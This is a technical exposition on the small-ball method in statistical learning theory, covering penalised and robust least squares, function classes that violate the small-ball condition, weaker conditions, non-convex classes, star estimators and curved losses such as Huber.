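In practice, one often minimises the average loss plus a penalty $\lambda\Psi(f)$, where $\Psi$ measures complexity. The small-ball argument needs little change. A function $f$ cannot be the minimiser if its average excess loss plus $\lambda(\Psi(f)-\Psi(f^*))$ is positive. The penalty can outweigh the noise for functions much more complex than $f^*$. For the rest, one uses $r_Q$ and $r_M$ on the part of the class near $f^*$ in complexity. Lecué and Mendelson found in their 2018 paper on regularisation that, with a suitable $\lambda$, the error is often almost as small as the best possible when $\Psi(f^*)$ is known in advance.

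The best-known example is the LASSO, which penalises the sum of the absolute coefficients. Lecué and Mendelson quote a standard bound for light-tailed noise, according to which the squared error is at most a constant times

$$\min\left\{\frac{\sigma^2s\log d}{N},\ \sigma\|t^*\|_1\sqrt{\frac{\log d}{N}}\right\},$$

where $t^*$ is the best coefficient vector, $s$ is the number of its non-zero entries and $\|t^*\|_1$ is the sum of their absolute values. Take $d=1{,}000$, $N=10{,}000$, $\sigma=0.1$ and $\|t^*\|_1=1$. If $t^*$ has a single non-zero entry, the bound based on sparsity is about 0.000007 and the one based on size is 0.0026. If all the entries equal 0.001, the sparsity bound rises to 0.0069, and the size bound is the better of the two. Their results for general penalties are of the second kind.

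A penalty can also encode outside knowledge. *Complexity Dependent Error Rates for Physics-informed Statistical Learning via the Small-ball Method* studies a $d$-dimensional linear class and a target that satisfies a known linear equation, such as a differential equation from physics. If the solutions within the class form a space of dimension $k$, a large enough penalty on violations of the equation lowers the bound on the squared error from order $\sigma^2d/(\delta N)$ to order $\sigma^2k/(\delta N)$. With $d=100$ and $k=5$, this makes the bound 20 times smaller, though it still contains the factor $1/\delta$.

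Penalised least squares is as vulnerable to heavy tails as ERM, and the same remedy works. *Learning from MOM's principles* (Lecué and Lerasle, 2017) combines median-of-means comparisons with penalties in a simpler relative of the tournament. When the noise has $q>2$ finite moments, the known failure probability of the ordinary LASSO is of order $N^{1-q/2}$ up to logarithms. The median-of-means version lowers it to $\exp(-c_2s\log(ed/s))$ for some constant $c_2>0$, under weaker assumptions on the inputs. It also tolerates arbitrary corruption of up to a constant times $s\log(ed/s)$ data points, whereas a single corrupted point can ruin the ordinary LASSO. For $d=10{,}000$ and $s=50$, $s\log(ed/s)$ is about 315.

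## Which function classes violate it, and what weaker conditions exist?

Linear functions of well-behaved coordinates satisfy the small-ball condition with constants that do not depend on the dimension, but richer classes often fail it altogether. One example is the class of all functions on $[0,1]$ with slope at most 1, with inputs drawn uniformly. For every width $w$, this class contains a tent-shaped function that rises to $w/2$ and vanishes outside an interval of length $w$. The tent differs from the zero function on a fraction $w$ of the inputs, so $\theta\le w$ for every $w$, and no positive $\theta$ works. The condition fails for the same reason in any class that contains pairs of functions differing only on arbitrarily rare events, as most classes in nonparametric statistics do.

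### Histograms and other localised bases

The class of all functions that are constant on each of $k$ equal cells of $[0,1]$ satisfies the small-ball condition only with $\theta\le1/k$, whatever $\kappa$ is, because the indicator of one cell is non-zero with probability $1/k$. For $\kappa\le1$, the condition holds with $\theta=1/k$, because $\|h\|^2$ is the average of the squared cell values and so at least one cell has a value of magnitude $\|h\|$ or more.

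Least squares on this class averages the observed $Y$ in each cell. If the noise is independent with variance $\sigma^2$, the squared error is about $\sigma^2k/N$, both in a cell with $N/k$ points and for the whole histogram. For $k=100$ and $N=10{,}000$, the chance that any cell holds fewer than half of its expected 100 points is below 0.0004.

The small-ball theorem for linear regression also applies here, with $d=k$, $\kappa=1$ and $\theta=1/k$, because the cell indicators multiplied by $\sqrt k$ have mean square 1 and the product of any two different indicators is 0. It bounds the squared error by $1{,}024\,\sigma^2k^3/(\delta N)$. The bound holds only for $N\ge1{,}024\,k^3$, which is about a billion points for 100 cells, and its order $k^3/N$ is too large by a factor of $k^2$.

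The loss comes from the counting argument. When every cell holds at least half its share of the points, the sample average of $h^2$ is at least half its true mean for every $h$ in the class, but the small-ball theorem guarantees only the fraction $\kappa^2\theta/16=1/(16k)$. The argument uses $\kappa^2\|h\|^2$ as a lower bound on the contribution of each hit, while the square of a cell's indicator at a hit is $k\|h\|^2$. This bound is loose because a function that is rarely non-zero must be large, relative to its norm, where it is non-zero.

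Saumard (2016), in *On optimality of empirical risk minimization in linear aggregation*, raised this objection to the theorem of Lecué and Mendelson. The objection also applies to piecewise polynomials of bounded degree and to compactly supported wavelets, whose finest basis functions are non-zero on about $1/k$ of the inputs. For all these classes the theorem gives a bound of $k^3/N$, while earlier work had shown that, with bounded noise, the excess risk of least squares is close to $\sigma^2k/N$.

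One might expect sines and cosines to do better, since they spread over the whole interval. A single cosine reaches half its norm on 77% of inputs. But waves of different frequencies can add up at one point and nearly cancel elsewhere. Saumard used the Fejér kernel,

$$F_l(t)=\frac{1}{l+1}\left(\frac{\sin((l+1)t/2)}{\sin(t/2)}\right)^2,$$

which combines the frequencies up to $l$, a class of dimension $k=2l+1$. For $l=50$ it has mean 1, norm 5.8 and a peak of 51, and it reaches half its norm on at most about 8% of inputs. In general $\theta$ is at most of order $k^{-3/4}$ for fixed $\kappa$, so the theorem cannot give a better rate than $k^{5/2}/N$. Saumard also proved that $\theta\ge(1-\kappa^2)/(2k)$ and left the exact order open. Powers of Fejér kernels of lower degree have sharper peaks, and they bring the upper bound down to order $k^{-1+\varepsilon}$ for any $\varepsilon>0$, so the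 lower bound is nearly exact. Least squares itself has no difficulty with this basis. For bounded data and $k$ somewhat below $\sqrt N$, Saumard showed that the excess risk is close to $k/N$ times the sum of the noise variance and the squared approximation error.

### Indicators of integers and the witness condition

*Fast Rates for General Unbounded Loss Functions* (Grünwald and Mehta, 2016) gives an example in which no positive $\theta$ exists but learning is still fast. Let $X$ be a positive integer that equals $j$ with probability $p_j=6/(\pi^2j^2)$, and let $Y$ be a standard normal variable independent of $X$. The class consists of the zero function and, for each $j$, the indicator $f_j$ of the event $X=j$. The best prediction is always 0, so $f^*=0$. The probability that $f_j$ differs from $f^*$ is $p_j$, which falls from 0.61 at $j=1$ to 0.00006 at $j=100$ and tends to 0.

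The excess loss of $f_j$ is $1-2Y$ when $X=j$ and 0 otherwise, so its excess risk is $p_j$. ERM can choose $f_j$ only if the sum $S_j$ of these excess losses over the sample is zero or negative. By Markov's inequality,

$$\Pr(S_j\le0)\le\mathbb{E}e^{-S_j/4}=\big(1-p_j(1-e^{-1/8})\big)^N\le e^{-0.117Np_j}.$$

Fewer than $\sqrt N$ integers have $p_j\ge20\log N/N$, and ERM chooses each of them with probability at most $N^{-2.3}$. So with probability greater than $1-1/N$, its excess risk is less than $20\log N/N$, which is a fast rate up to the logarithm. The class is not convex, but this does not slow the rate because $f^*$ is the true regression function.

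Grünwald and Mehta derive fast rates from a pair of conditions on the excess loss $\mathcal{L}_f$. The strong central condition requires a constant $\eta>0$ with $\mathbb{E}e^{-\eta\mathcal{L}_f}\le1$ for every $f$, which makes it exponentially unlikely that $f$ beats $f^*$ by a wide margin. In the example it holds with $\eta=1/2$. The witness condition requires constants $u>0$ and $0<c\le1$ such that, for every $f$ in the class,

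$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}_f\,\mathbf 1\{\mathcal{L}_f\le u\}\big]\ \ge\ c\,\mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}_f .$$

A fixed share of the excess risk must remain after excluding the outcomes where $f$ does worse than $f^*$ by more than $u$. For the indicators, $p_j$ multiplies both sides and cancels, so with $u=3$ the share is 0.36 for every $j$.

The witness condition excludes functions whose risk comes mainly from large losses that are too rare for a sample to reveal. Suppose $f^*$ always has loss 1, while $f_j$ has loss $2j$ with probability $1/j$ and loss 0 otherwise. The risk of $f_j$ is 2, but its loss will probably be 0 at every point in a sample much smaller than $j$, so ERM will choose it over $f^*$. The small-ball condition also restricts rare large values, but it measures them against the function's own norm, while the witness condition uses a fixed level. An indicator differs from $f^*$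 by at most 1, so choosing one whose errors the sample has missed adds little risk.

Neither condition implies the other, since the witness condition involves $Y$ and the small-ball condition does not. The witness condition holds if the excess loss never exceeds a constant. It also holds for convex classes with heavy-tailed $Y$, provided the predictions are bounded by some $b$ and the mean of $Y^2$ given $X$ never exceeds some $C$. In that case, we can take $c=1/2$ and $u=16(\sqrt C+b)^2$.

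This approach gives a weaker result for heavy-tailed noise. When $Y$ has only finitely many moments, the strong central condition fails for the squared loss. Under a weaker condition, and with $s$ finite moments, Grünwald and Mehta obtain a rate of $N^{-s/(s+2)}$ up to logarithms for classes of moderate size, for example $N^{-2/3}$ when $s=4$. They note that this rate is not optimal and that their theory does not recover Mendelson's rates.

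### Truncated squares

The truncation argument of Xu and Zeevi also shows which part of the small-ball condition one can relax. For any level $T$, $\min(h^2,T^2)$ never exceeds $h^2$, so a lower bound on its sample average is also one for $h^2$. If $T=\kappa\|h\|$, the small-ball condition gives the truncated square a mean of at least $\kappa^2\theta\|h\|^2$. Conversely, suppose that truncation at $T=A\|h\|$ leaves a mean of at least $c\|h\|^2$. Splitting at $\kappa\|h\|$, with $\kappa^2<c$, gives

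$$c\|h\|^2\ \le\ \kappa^2\|h\|^2+A^2\|h\|^2\,\Pr\big(|h(X)|\ge\kappa\|h\|\big),$$

and hence $\theta\ge(c-\kappa^2)/A^2$. The small-ball condition therefore says that cutting off every difference at a fixed multiple of its own norm leaves a fixed share of its mean square.

Now let the level vary. Consider the functions of norm $r$ in a class that is star-shaped around 0, and suppose that truncation at $T$ leaves at least half of each mean square. The truncated squares have slope at most $2T$, never exceed $T^2$, and have $L_2$ norm at most $Tr$. The classical tools, contraction and Talagrand's inequality, then give a lower isometry at all distances beyond $r$ if

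$$R(r)\le c_1\frac{r^2}{T},\qquad\text{except with probability at most }2e^{-c_2Nr^2/T^2},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are absolute constants. If $T$ is proportional to $r$, this compares $R(r)$ with $r$, as the small-ball theorem does. If $T$ is a fixed bound on the whole class, it compares $R(r)$ with $r^2$, as the classical theorem does.

For histograms, $|h|$ never exceeds $\sqrt k\|h\|$, so truncation at $T=\sqrt k\,r$ removes nothing. Since $R(r)\le r\sqrt{k/N}$, the requirement becomes $N\ge Ck^2$ for a constant $C$. The lower isometry then keeps a constant fraction of the norm, and least squares has squared error of the correct order, $\sigma^2k/(\delta N)$. This sample size is still larger than necessary, because on the order of $k\log k$ points are enough to fill every cell.

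Xu and Zeevi keep the small-ball condition, so their regression theorems do not cover these extra classes. They pass from one radius to all larger ones by repeatedly doubling the radius, which does not require a star-shaped class and adds only a term of order $\log\log N$.

### Dropping the uniform condition

Mendelson acknowledged in 2017 that natural classes fail his condition. His replacement, the stable lower bound, describes how the sample behaves for a single function. With high probability, after the removal of any $\ell$ of the $N$ sample points, the remaining ones must satisfy

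$$\frac1N\sum_{i\ \text{kept}}h(X_i)^2\ \ge\ (1-\varepsilon)\|h\|^2 .$$

A function bounded by $M$ has this property with $\ell$ of order $\varepsilon N\|h\|^2/M^2$. The same holds for an unbounded function if $M$ is a level at which truncating the function removes little of its norm.

Stability makes it possible to use a net (a finite set of functions that approximates the class in $L_2$ norm) even with heavy tails. Let $g$ be the function in the net nearest to $h$. The difference $h-g$ has a small norm but may be very large at a few sample points, which breaks the textbook argument. With a stable lower bound, one can discard those points because $g$ still has nearly all of its norm on the others.

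The assumption therefore concerns only functions at the distance $r$ of interest, and its parameters may depend on $r$. The guaranteed fraction $1-\varepsilon$ can be close to 1, whereas the original theorem gave $\kappa^2\theta/16$. Mendelson also proved a version in which the sample is divided into blocks and the bound holds on most of them, as median-of-means tournaments require. For the smallest singular value of a random matrix, the general theorem comes within a logarithm of the best known bounds.

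For bounded classes, however, the new condition on $r$ is less favourable. If the $L_p$ norms of the differences are at most $M$ for some $p>2$, Mendelson requires

$$R(r)\ \le\ c\,r\left(\frac rM\right)^{p/(p-2)} .$$

When $R(r)$ is about $r\sqrt{d/N}$, solving for $r$ gives a squared radius of order $M^2(d/N)^{1-2/p}$. This is $M^2d/N$ for functions with values in $[-M,M]$ ($p=\infty$), but it increases to $M^2\sqrt{d/N}$ for $p=4$ and $M^2(d/N)^{1/3}$ for $p=3$. The radius depends on $M$ rather than on the noise, so the bound no longer gives zero error for noiseless linear regression.

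### Constants that worsen at small distances

A more flexible condition puts boundedness and small-ball behaviour on one scale. Ziemann and Tu (2022), in *Learning with little mixing*, assume that

$$\mathbb{E}\,h(X)^4\ \le\ C\,\big(\mathbb{E}\,h(X)^2\big)^\alpha,\qquad 1\le\alpha\le2,$$

and call this hypercontractivity. At $\alpha=2$ it bounds the ratio of the $L_4$ and $L_2$ norms, which implies the small-ball condition by the Paley–Zygmund inequality. At $\alpha=1$ every class bounded by $B$ satisfies it with $C=B^2$. A bounded class whose $L_{2+\varepsilon}$ and $L_2$ norms are comparable, for some $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 2, has $\alpha=1+\varepsilon/2$.

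The constant $C$ may also depend on the distance $r$ from $f^*$, and the inequality needs to hold only on a finite net of functions at that distance. Any finite set of non-zero bounded functions satisfies the inequality with $\alpha=2$ and some $C$, so all that matters is how quickly $C(r)$ grows as $r$ shrinks and the net becomes finer. Ziemann and Tu show that for some infinite-dimensional classes of smooth functions, $C(r)$ grows only as a power of $\log(1/r)$. For histograms, $C=k$ at every distance.

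They developed the condition for time series $Y_t=f^*(X_t)+W_t$, in which the inputs may depend on one another and the noise has mean zero given the past. The usual approach splits the series into well-separated blocks and treats them as independent. This in effect divides the sample size by the mixing time, the time the process takes to forget its past. Ziemann and Tu avoid this by bounding only the lower tail. Let $G\ge1$ measure the dependence among the inputs, with $G=1$ when they are independent. For one function at distance $r$, an inequality of Samson gives

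$$\Pr\left(\frac1N\sum_t h(X_t)^2\le\frac12\|h\|^2\right)\ \le\ \exp\left(-\frac{N\,r^{4-2\alpha}}{8\,C(r)\,G^2}\right),$$

where $\|h\|^2$ is the mean square averaged over the whole series. A union bound over the net and a scaling argument then give a lower isometry with the fraction 1/8. Dependence enters the final error bound only through this probability. When $\alpha=2$ and $C$ is constant, the probability becomes negligible after a finite burn-in period, and from then on the bound has the same order as for independent data.

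Ziemann and Tu checked this by simulating a series in 25 dimensions, in which each state was a piecewise-linear function of the previous one plus noise. They fitted the model by least squares to a single series and to independent draws with the same distribution at each time. As the series grew longer, the errors of the two fits converged. The errors took longer to converge when the dependence on past states decayed more slowly.

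The indicators of Grünwald and Mehta lie just outside the range in which dependence drops out. Their fourth and second moments both equal $p_j=r^2$, so the condition holds with either $\alpha=1$, or $\alpha=2$ and $C(r)=1/r^2$. The exponent is then proportional to $Nr^2$, which stays bounded at the fast rate $r^2\approx1/N$, however long the series is. The theorem also requires the class to be bounded and to contain the true regression function. Truncation can extend the theorem to some unbounded processes, such as stable linear systems with Gaussian noise, but the second requirement is harder to remove. Ziemann and Tu cite a lower bound for linear regression showing that dependence can unavoidably reduce the effective sample size when the model is wrong.

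The later paper *Physics-informed learning under mixing* (2025) uses the case $\alpha=2$. It proves the inequality only for the functions that its error bound involves, and uses it to bound the probability of a lower isometry.

### How much of the class must satisfy it?

The proof uses the small-ball condition only for differences $h=f-f^*$ with norm larger than the target accuracy $r$, which makes the condition much easier to satisfy. If no difference exceeds $M$ in absolute value, splitting the mean square of $h$ at $|h|=\kappa\|h\|$ gives $\theta\ge(1-\kappa^2)r^2/M^2$ whenever $\|h\|>r$. Every bounded class therefore satisfies the condition at any fixed accuracy, including the tents and the indicators of integers.

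This answers the objection that the condition excludes rich classes, but not the objection that it leads to poor rates. With $\theta$ proportional to $r^2$, the small-ball theorem requires $R(r)$ to be at most of order $r^3/M^2$. If $R(r)$ is about $r\sqrt{d/N}$, the smallest squared radius the theorem allows is of order $M^2\sqrt{d/N}$, a slow rate, while truncating the squares at $M$ gives $M^2d/N$. For the indicators of integers, a single function makes $R(r)$ of order $r/\sqrt N$, so the small-ball theorem cannot guarantee a squared error below order $1/\sqrt N$, although ERM achieves $\log N/N$.

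Considering only differences from $f^*$ helps in some classes, because two functions that are hard to tell apart may both be easy to tell from $f^*$. It doesn't help in a linear space, where the differences from $f^*$ make up the whole space, so one needs further knowledge of the target. For sines and cosines, Saumard assumes that the regression function is smooth and applies the small-ball argument only to smooth functions, for which the constants do not depend on $k$. Least squares then attains the order $\sigma^2k/N$, provided that the noise is independent with finite variance and $k$ stays below about $N^{1/3}$.

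To extend their theory to classes with unbounded risk, Grünwald and Mehta assume the small-ball condition only for differences $f - f^*$ where $f$ has excess risk above a fixed level. Below that level, they assume instead that the mean of $\mathcal{L}_f^2$ is at most a constant times the mean of $\mathcal{L}_f$. The level does not shrink as $N$ grows, so $\theta$ does not shrink either, and the small-ball condition does not worsen the rate.

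## What if the class is not convex or the loss is not squared?

Mendelson's error theorem assumes a convex class and the squared loss, and neural networks trained as classifiers usually violate both assumptions. A network is a function built from layers of simple units, with many adjustable weights. Each unit applies an activation function to its input, and the architecture fixes the number of layers and units. *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks* (2018) proves that the functions a fixed architecture can produce do not form a convex set, except possibly when the activation is a polynomial. For example, a network with one hidden unit and the common ReLU activation, $\max(s,0)$, computes $a\max(wx+b,0)+c$, which is constant on one side of some point. Both $\max(x,0)$ and $\max(-x,0)$ have this form, but their average, $|x|/2$, slopes on both sides of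 zero and so needs two units. For ReLU and many other activations, allowing for approximation does not restore convexity, because the set of all functions within any fixed distance of the class is not convex either.

Classifiers also usually minimise a different loss, cross-entropy, which depends on the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. Unlike the squared loss, cross-entropy has almost no curvature in some regions.

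### Two constants

The small-ball condition alone does not give fast rates, even for a class of two functions. Let the class contain only the constants $-1$ and $+1$, and let $Y$ equal 1 with probability $\frac12+\frac1{2\sqrt N}$ and $-1$ otherwise. The two functions differ by 2 at every input, so the condition holds with $\kappa=\theta=1$. The risk of $+1$ is $2-2/\sqrt N$ and the risk of $-1$ is $2+2/\sqrt N$. Hence $f^*=1$, and choosing $-1$ has an excess risk of $4/\sqrt N$.

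ERM picks the more frequent label in the sample. The sum of the labels has mean $\sqrt N$ and a standard deviation just below $\sqrt N$, so it is negative, and ERM picks the wrong label, in about 16% of large samples. For $N=10{,}000$, the label 1 has probability 0.505, and the mistake raises the risk by 0.04, which is 400 times $1/N$. Majority vote is the best test for telling this distribution from its mirror image, in which $-1$ is the likelier label. Any rule that must return one of the two constants therefore errs at least about 16% of the time under at least one of the two distributions.

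The quadratic part of the small-ball argument works here, because for $h=-2$ the sample average of $h^2$ is exactly 4. The noise, $\xi=1-Y$, causes the problem, because the mean of $2\xi h$ is $-4+4/\sqrt N$, which cancels nearly all of the quadratic term. In a convex class this mean cannot be negative.

### A target inside the class

The noise term does not require convexity if the class contains the true regression function and the noise is independent of $X$, because the mean of $\xi h(X)$ is then zero for every $h$. In the example, the true regression function is the constant $1/\sqrt N$. If we add it to the class, the three constants still do not form a convex set, but ERM picks the one closest to the average label, which is $1/\sqrt N$ except with exponentially small probability.

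The proof also used convexity to extend the lower isometry from one radius to all larger ones. Without convexity, we can enlarge the class by adding the segments from $f^*$ to every other function, or use Xu and Zeevi's method of doubling the radius. Xu and Zeevi constructed an example to show that the choice can matter. They consider linear functions of Gaussian inputs whose coefficient vectors $t$ differ from the true vector $t^*$ in at most $|t-t^*|^2$ coordinates, so vectors close to $t^*$ differ from it in few coordinates. Adding the segments destroys this property, because a point on the segment to a distant vector can be close to $t^*$ and still differ from it in many coordinates. By doubling the radius, Xu and Zeevi get a squared error of order $\sigma^2s\log(d/\delta)/N$, where $s$ is the number of non-zero entries of $t^*$. With the segments, the bound also grows with the largest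 distance in the class. They left open whether this effect occurs in practice.

If the target is inside a network class, some network of exactly the chosen size computes the true regression function. This assumption is natural in a simulation where one network generates the data for another, but hard to justify for real data such as photographs or house prices.

### The star estimator

Another remedy is to let the procedure return a function from outside the class. In the two-constant example, predicting 0 has risk 1, about half the risk of either constant. The same happens whenever two functions $f$ and $g$ fit a sample about equally well but are far apart. Since

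$$\Big(\frac{a+b}2\Big)^2=\frac{a^2+b^2}2-\frac{(a-b)^2}4,$$

the sample loss of their midpoint is below the average of their two losses by a quarter of their squared distance on the sample.

Audibert's star estimator, introduced in 2008 for finite classes, uses this. It finds the empirical risk minimiser $\hat g$ in the class, then minimises the empirical risk again over the segments joining $\hat g$ to the other members, and returns the result $\hat f$. For the two constants, the only segment is the interval $[-1,1]$, so $\hat f$ is the average label, and its expected risk exceeds that of the best constant in the interval by only about $1/N$. With three functions that are not on one line, the search covers only two sides of the triangle they form.

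Liang, Rakhlin and Sridharan (2015), in *Learning with Square Loss*, extended the analysis to arbitrary classes. They proved that on every sample, and for every $f$ in the class,

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N(f(X_i)-Y_i)^2-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N(\hat f(X_i)-Y_i)^2\ \ge\ \frac{c}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N(\hat f-f)(X_i)^2,\qquad c=\frac1{18}.$$

Ordinary ERM guarantees only that the left side is nonnegative. In a convex class, the star estimator is the same as ERM, and the inequality holds with $c=1$.

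Now apply the inequality to $f=f^*$ and write $h=\hat f-f^*$. The sample average of the excess loss is then not merely at most zero but at most $-\frac cN\sum h(X_i)^2$. Subtracting it from the true mean shows that the excess risk of $\hat f$ is at most

$$2\Big(\mathbb{E}\,\xi h(X)-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\xi_ih(X_i)\Big)+\|h\|^2-\frac{1+c}N\sum_{i=1}^Nh(X_i)^2 .$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the expectation over a new pair $(X,Y)$ with $h$ held fixed. The mean of $\xi h$ appears only together with its sample average, so the sign of the mean no longer matters.

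The last two terms must have a negative sum, but the small-ball condition is too weak to guarantee this. The fraction of $\|h\|^2$ that it guarantees on the sample, $\kappa^2\theta/16$, is at most 1/16. Liang and colleagues need at least $1-c/4=71/72$, which leaves about $-0.04$ times the sample average of $h^2$. They first assumed only the small-ball condition, but Mendelson pointed out that it was not enough. The stronger lower isometry holds for large samples if, in addition, the $L_q$ norm of every function is at most a fixed multiple of its $L_2$ norm for some $q>2$. For linear functions of Gaussian inputs, the sharp bound on the smallest singular value implies that about $20{,}600\,d$ points are enough.

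### Offset Rademacher complexity

After symmetrisation, what remains to be bounded is a supremum of the form

$$\sup_{h}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\big(\varepsilon_i\,h(X_i)-c'h(X_i)^2\big),$$

where $c'>0$ is a constant. Liang and colleagues call its expected value the offset Rademacher complexity. For unbounded noise, the sign $\varepsilon_i$ also multiplies $\xi_i$. The subtracted squares make localisation automatic. A function with large values can correlate strongly with the signs, but its squares cost it more than it gains, so no one has to find a radius at which the two balance.

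For all linear functions on $\mathbb{R}^d$ the supremum has a closed form, and its mean over the signs is exactly $d/(4c'N)$ whenever the sample points span the space. This is the fast rate, obtained without a fixed point or any assumption about tails. For a finite set of $M$ functions the complexity is at most $\log M/(2c'N)$. The exponential of $2c'$ times the sum for one function has mean at most 1 over the signs, because the mean of $e^{2c'\varepsilon_iv}$ is at most $e^{2c'^2v^2}$ for any number $v$. The standard bound on the maximum of $M$ such variables then gives the result.

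The star estimator searches infinitely many functions even if the class is finite, so the general theory gives a bound of $(\log\max(M,N))/N$ instead of the $(\log M)/N$ from Audibert's direct analysis. This gap disappears for larger classes. If covering the class to accuracy $\epsilon$ takes about $\exp(\epsilon^{-p})$ functions, with $0<p<2$, the excess risk is of order $N^{-2/(2+p)}$. For example, functions on $[0,1]$ with slope at most 1 and bounded values have $p=1$, which gives $N^{-2/3}$.

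That class fails the small-ball condition because of its tents, but the rate still holds. For bounded data, Liang and colleagues' bound on the expected excess risk requires neither the small-ball condition nor a lower isometry. Their high-probability bound for unbounded data requires the lower isometry, a bounded ratio of fourth moments to squared second moments, and noise with a finite fourth moment. *Exponential Tail Local Rademacher Complexity Risk Bounds Without the Bernstein Condition* (2022) later proved offset-complexity bounds whose failure probability falls exponentially.

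For networks, the second step would mean searching for the best weighted average of a trained network and another network of the same architecture. Such an average is a network with twice as many units in each layer. The theory assumes that both steps find a global minimum, which nobody can guarantee when training networks.

### Passing to the convex hull

The convex hull of a class consists of all weighted averages of its members. Diego Marcondes, in the October 2026 version of *Complexity Dependent Error Rates for Physics-informed Statistical Learning via the Small-ball Method*, keeps ERM in the original class but carries out the small-ball argument in the closure of the hull. Let $g^*$ be the best function in this closure and $f^*$, as before, the best in the class. The gap $\Delta$ is the risk of $f^*$ minus the risk of $g^*$. A second quantity, $d_N$, allows for chance, so that with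 probability at least $1-\delta'$ the average loss of $f^*$ on the sample exceeds that of $g^*$ by at most $\Delta+d_N$.

Marcondes's theorem also covers penalties. Without one it takes the following form. Suppose the hull satisfies the small-ball condition with constants $\kappa$ and $\theta$, and let $r$ be the larger of the version-space radius and the noise radius of the hull. Then with probability at least $1-\delta-\delta'-2e^{-\theta^2N/2}$,

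$$\|\hat f-g^*\|^2\ \le\ \max\Big\{r^2,\ \frac{32}{\kappa^2\theta}\,(\Delta+d_N)\Big\}.$$

The proof slightly modifies the one for the convex case. Because the hull is convex, every function in it further than $r$ from $g^*$ has an average loss on the sample that exceeds that of $g^*$ by at least $\kappa^2\theta/32$ times the squared distance. ERM's average loss on the sample is at most that of $f^*$, so it exceeds that of $g^*$ by at most $\Delta+d_N$. Combining these two inequalities gives the bound.

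If $g^*$ belongs to the original class, both $\Delta$ and $d_N$ are zero and the bound is as good as for a convex class with the same radii. This includes the case where the target is in the class and the noise is independent. Otherwise $d_N$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$ under mild moment conditions, but $\Delta$ does not shrink. In the example with two constants, the hull is the interval $[-1,1]$, $g^*=1/\sqrt N$ and $\Delta=(1-1/\sqrt N)^2$. With $\kappa=\theta=1$ and large $N$, the right side is about 32, while the squared distance from $g^*$ to any constant in the interval is at most about 1. The bound therefore holds but gives no information, as must happen when ERM fails.

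Even when $\Delta=0$, the radii depend on the size of the hull. Marcondes gives the example of linear functions that use only $s$ of $d$ coordinates, without fixing which ones. Their hull contains every linear function, so the squared error bound is proportional to $d$. Methods that exploit sparsity have bounds proportional to $s\log(ed/s)$, which is about 32 times smaller for $d=10{,}000$ and $s=50$.

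The hull may also violate the small-ball condition when the class satisfies it comfortably. Let $X$ consist of ten independent random signs, and let the class contain the 1,024 products of subsets of these signs, counting the empty product as 1, together with their negatives. Two different functions in this class differ by 2 in absolute value on at least half of all inputs, so the condition holds with $\kappa=1$ and $\theta=1/2$. But the average of the 1,024 products is

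$$\prod_{i=1}^{10}\frac{1+x_i}2,$$

which is 1 if all ten signs are positive and 0 otherwise. The zero function is in the hull too, as the average of any product and its negative. The hull therefore has $\theta\le1/1{,}024$. With more signs the value of $\theta$ for the hull falls towards zero, while the class keeps $\theta=1/2$.

### Where a loss needs curvature

For losses other than the square, Mendelson considers a cost $\ell(f(X)-Y)$, where $\ell$ is convex, symmetric about 0 and smooth except perhaps at two points. A Taylor expansion of the excess loss around $\xi$ gives

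$$\mathcal{L}_f=\ell'(\xi)\,h(X)+\tfrac12\,\ell''(Z)\,h(X)^2,$$

with $Z$ somewhere between $\xi$ and $\xi+h(X)$. For the squared loss, $\ell'(\xi)=2\xi$ and $\ell''=2$, and the formula reduces to the earlier one. In general, $\ell'(\xi)$ takes the place of the noise, and its product with $h(X)$ must again have a mean that is not negative. This holds for convex classes, and for any class that contains the target if the noise is independent and symmetric.

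The quadratic term helps only at sample points where both $h(X_i)$ and the curvature $\ell''(Z_i)$ are large enough. Since $\ell$ is convex, the term is never negative, so the counting argument can discard inconvenient points. The small-ball condition provides a fraction of points where $|h(X_i)|$ is at least $\kappa\|h\|/2$. Chebyshev's inequality limits how often $|h(X_i)|$ or $|\xi_i|$ is much larger than its norm. After removing those points, Mendelson still has at least $\theta N/100$ points at which

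$$|Z_i|\ \le\ C\,(\|h\|+\|\xi\|),$$

where $C$ depends only on $\kappa$ and $\theta$. The loss therefore needs curvature only on this range.

The range still grows with $\|h\|$, but convexity of the loss removes most of that dependence. Along a ray from $f^*$, doubling $h$ exactly doubles the noise term and at least doubles the quadratic term. So if the quadratic term outweighs the noise at a distance of about $\|\xi\|$, it also does so further out. As long as $r_Q$ is not larger than $\|\xi\|$, curvature on an interval $[0,C'\|\xi\|]$ is enough. With independent symmetric noise that is rarely close to zero, the loss may even have zero curvature at 0, as $\ell(t)=t^4$ does, because $h(X_i)$ has the same sign as $\xi_i$ at a fair share of the points, which pushes $Z_i$ further from 0 than $\xi_i$.

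Let $\rho$ be the least curvature of the loss on the required interval. The error bound is still $2\max\{r_Q,r_M\}$. The version-space radius $r_Q$ does not depend on the loss. The noise radius $r_M$ now uses the multipliers $\ell'(\xi_i)$ and a threshold proportional to $\rho$, so for linear classes it is of order $\sqrt{d/N}$ times the typical size of $\ell'(\xi)$, divided by $\rho$. The theorem also requires $r_M$ to be at most $\max\{\|\xi\|,2r_Q\}$, which a large enough sample ensures.

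A good loss for heavy-tailed noise is therefore curved up to about the noise level and grows slowly beyond it. The Huber loss is $t^2/2$ for $|t|\le\gamma$ and $\gamma|t|-\gamma^2/2$ otherwise, so its multipliers never exceed $\gamma$. With $\gamma$ proportional to $\|\xi\|$, Mendelson obtained a squared error of order $\|\xi\|^2(d+\log(1/\delta))/N$ for linear functions of light-tailed inputs, even if the noise has only a finite variance. This bound grows only with $\log(1/\delta)$, whereas the least-squares bound is proportional to $1/\delta$. The improvement requires knowing the noise level well enough to set $\gamma$. If the noise is skewed, the best function $f^*$ for the Huber loss may also differ from the one for the squared loss.

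### Cross-entropy and confident predictions

Mendelson's other example is a logistic loss with curvature $2e^t/(1+e^t)^2$, which falls from $1/2$ at $t=0$ to about 0.013 at $t=5$ and 0.00009 at $t=10$. The resulting error bound for linear regression contains a factor that grows exponentially with $\|\xi\|$. The loss has a similar shape to cross-entropy, but it is a regression loss that depends on $f(X)-Y$. If the correct label is 1, a score of 10 incurs the same loss as a score of $-8$.

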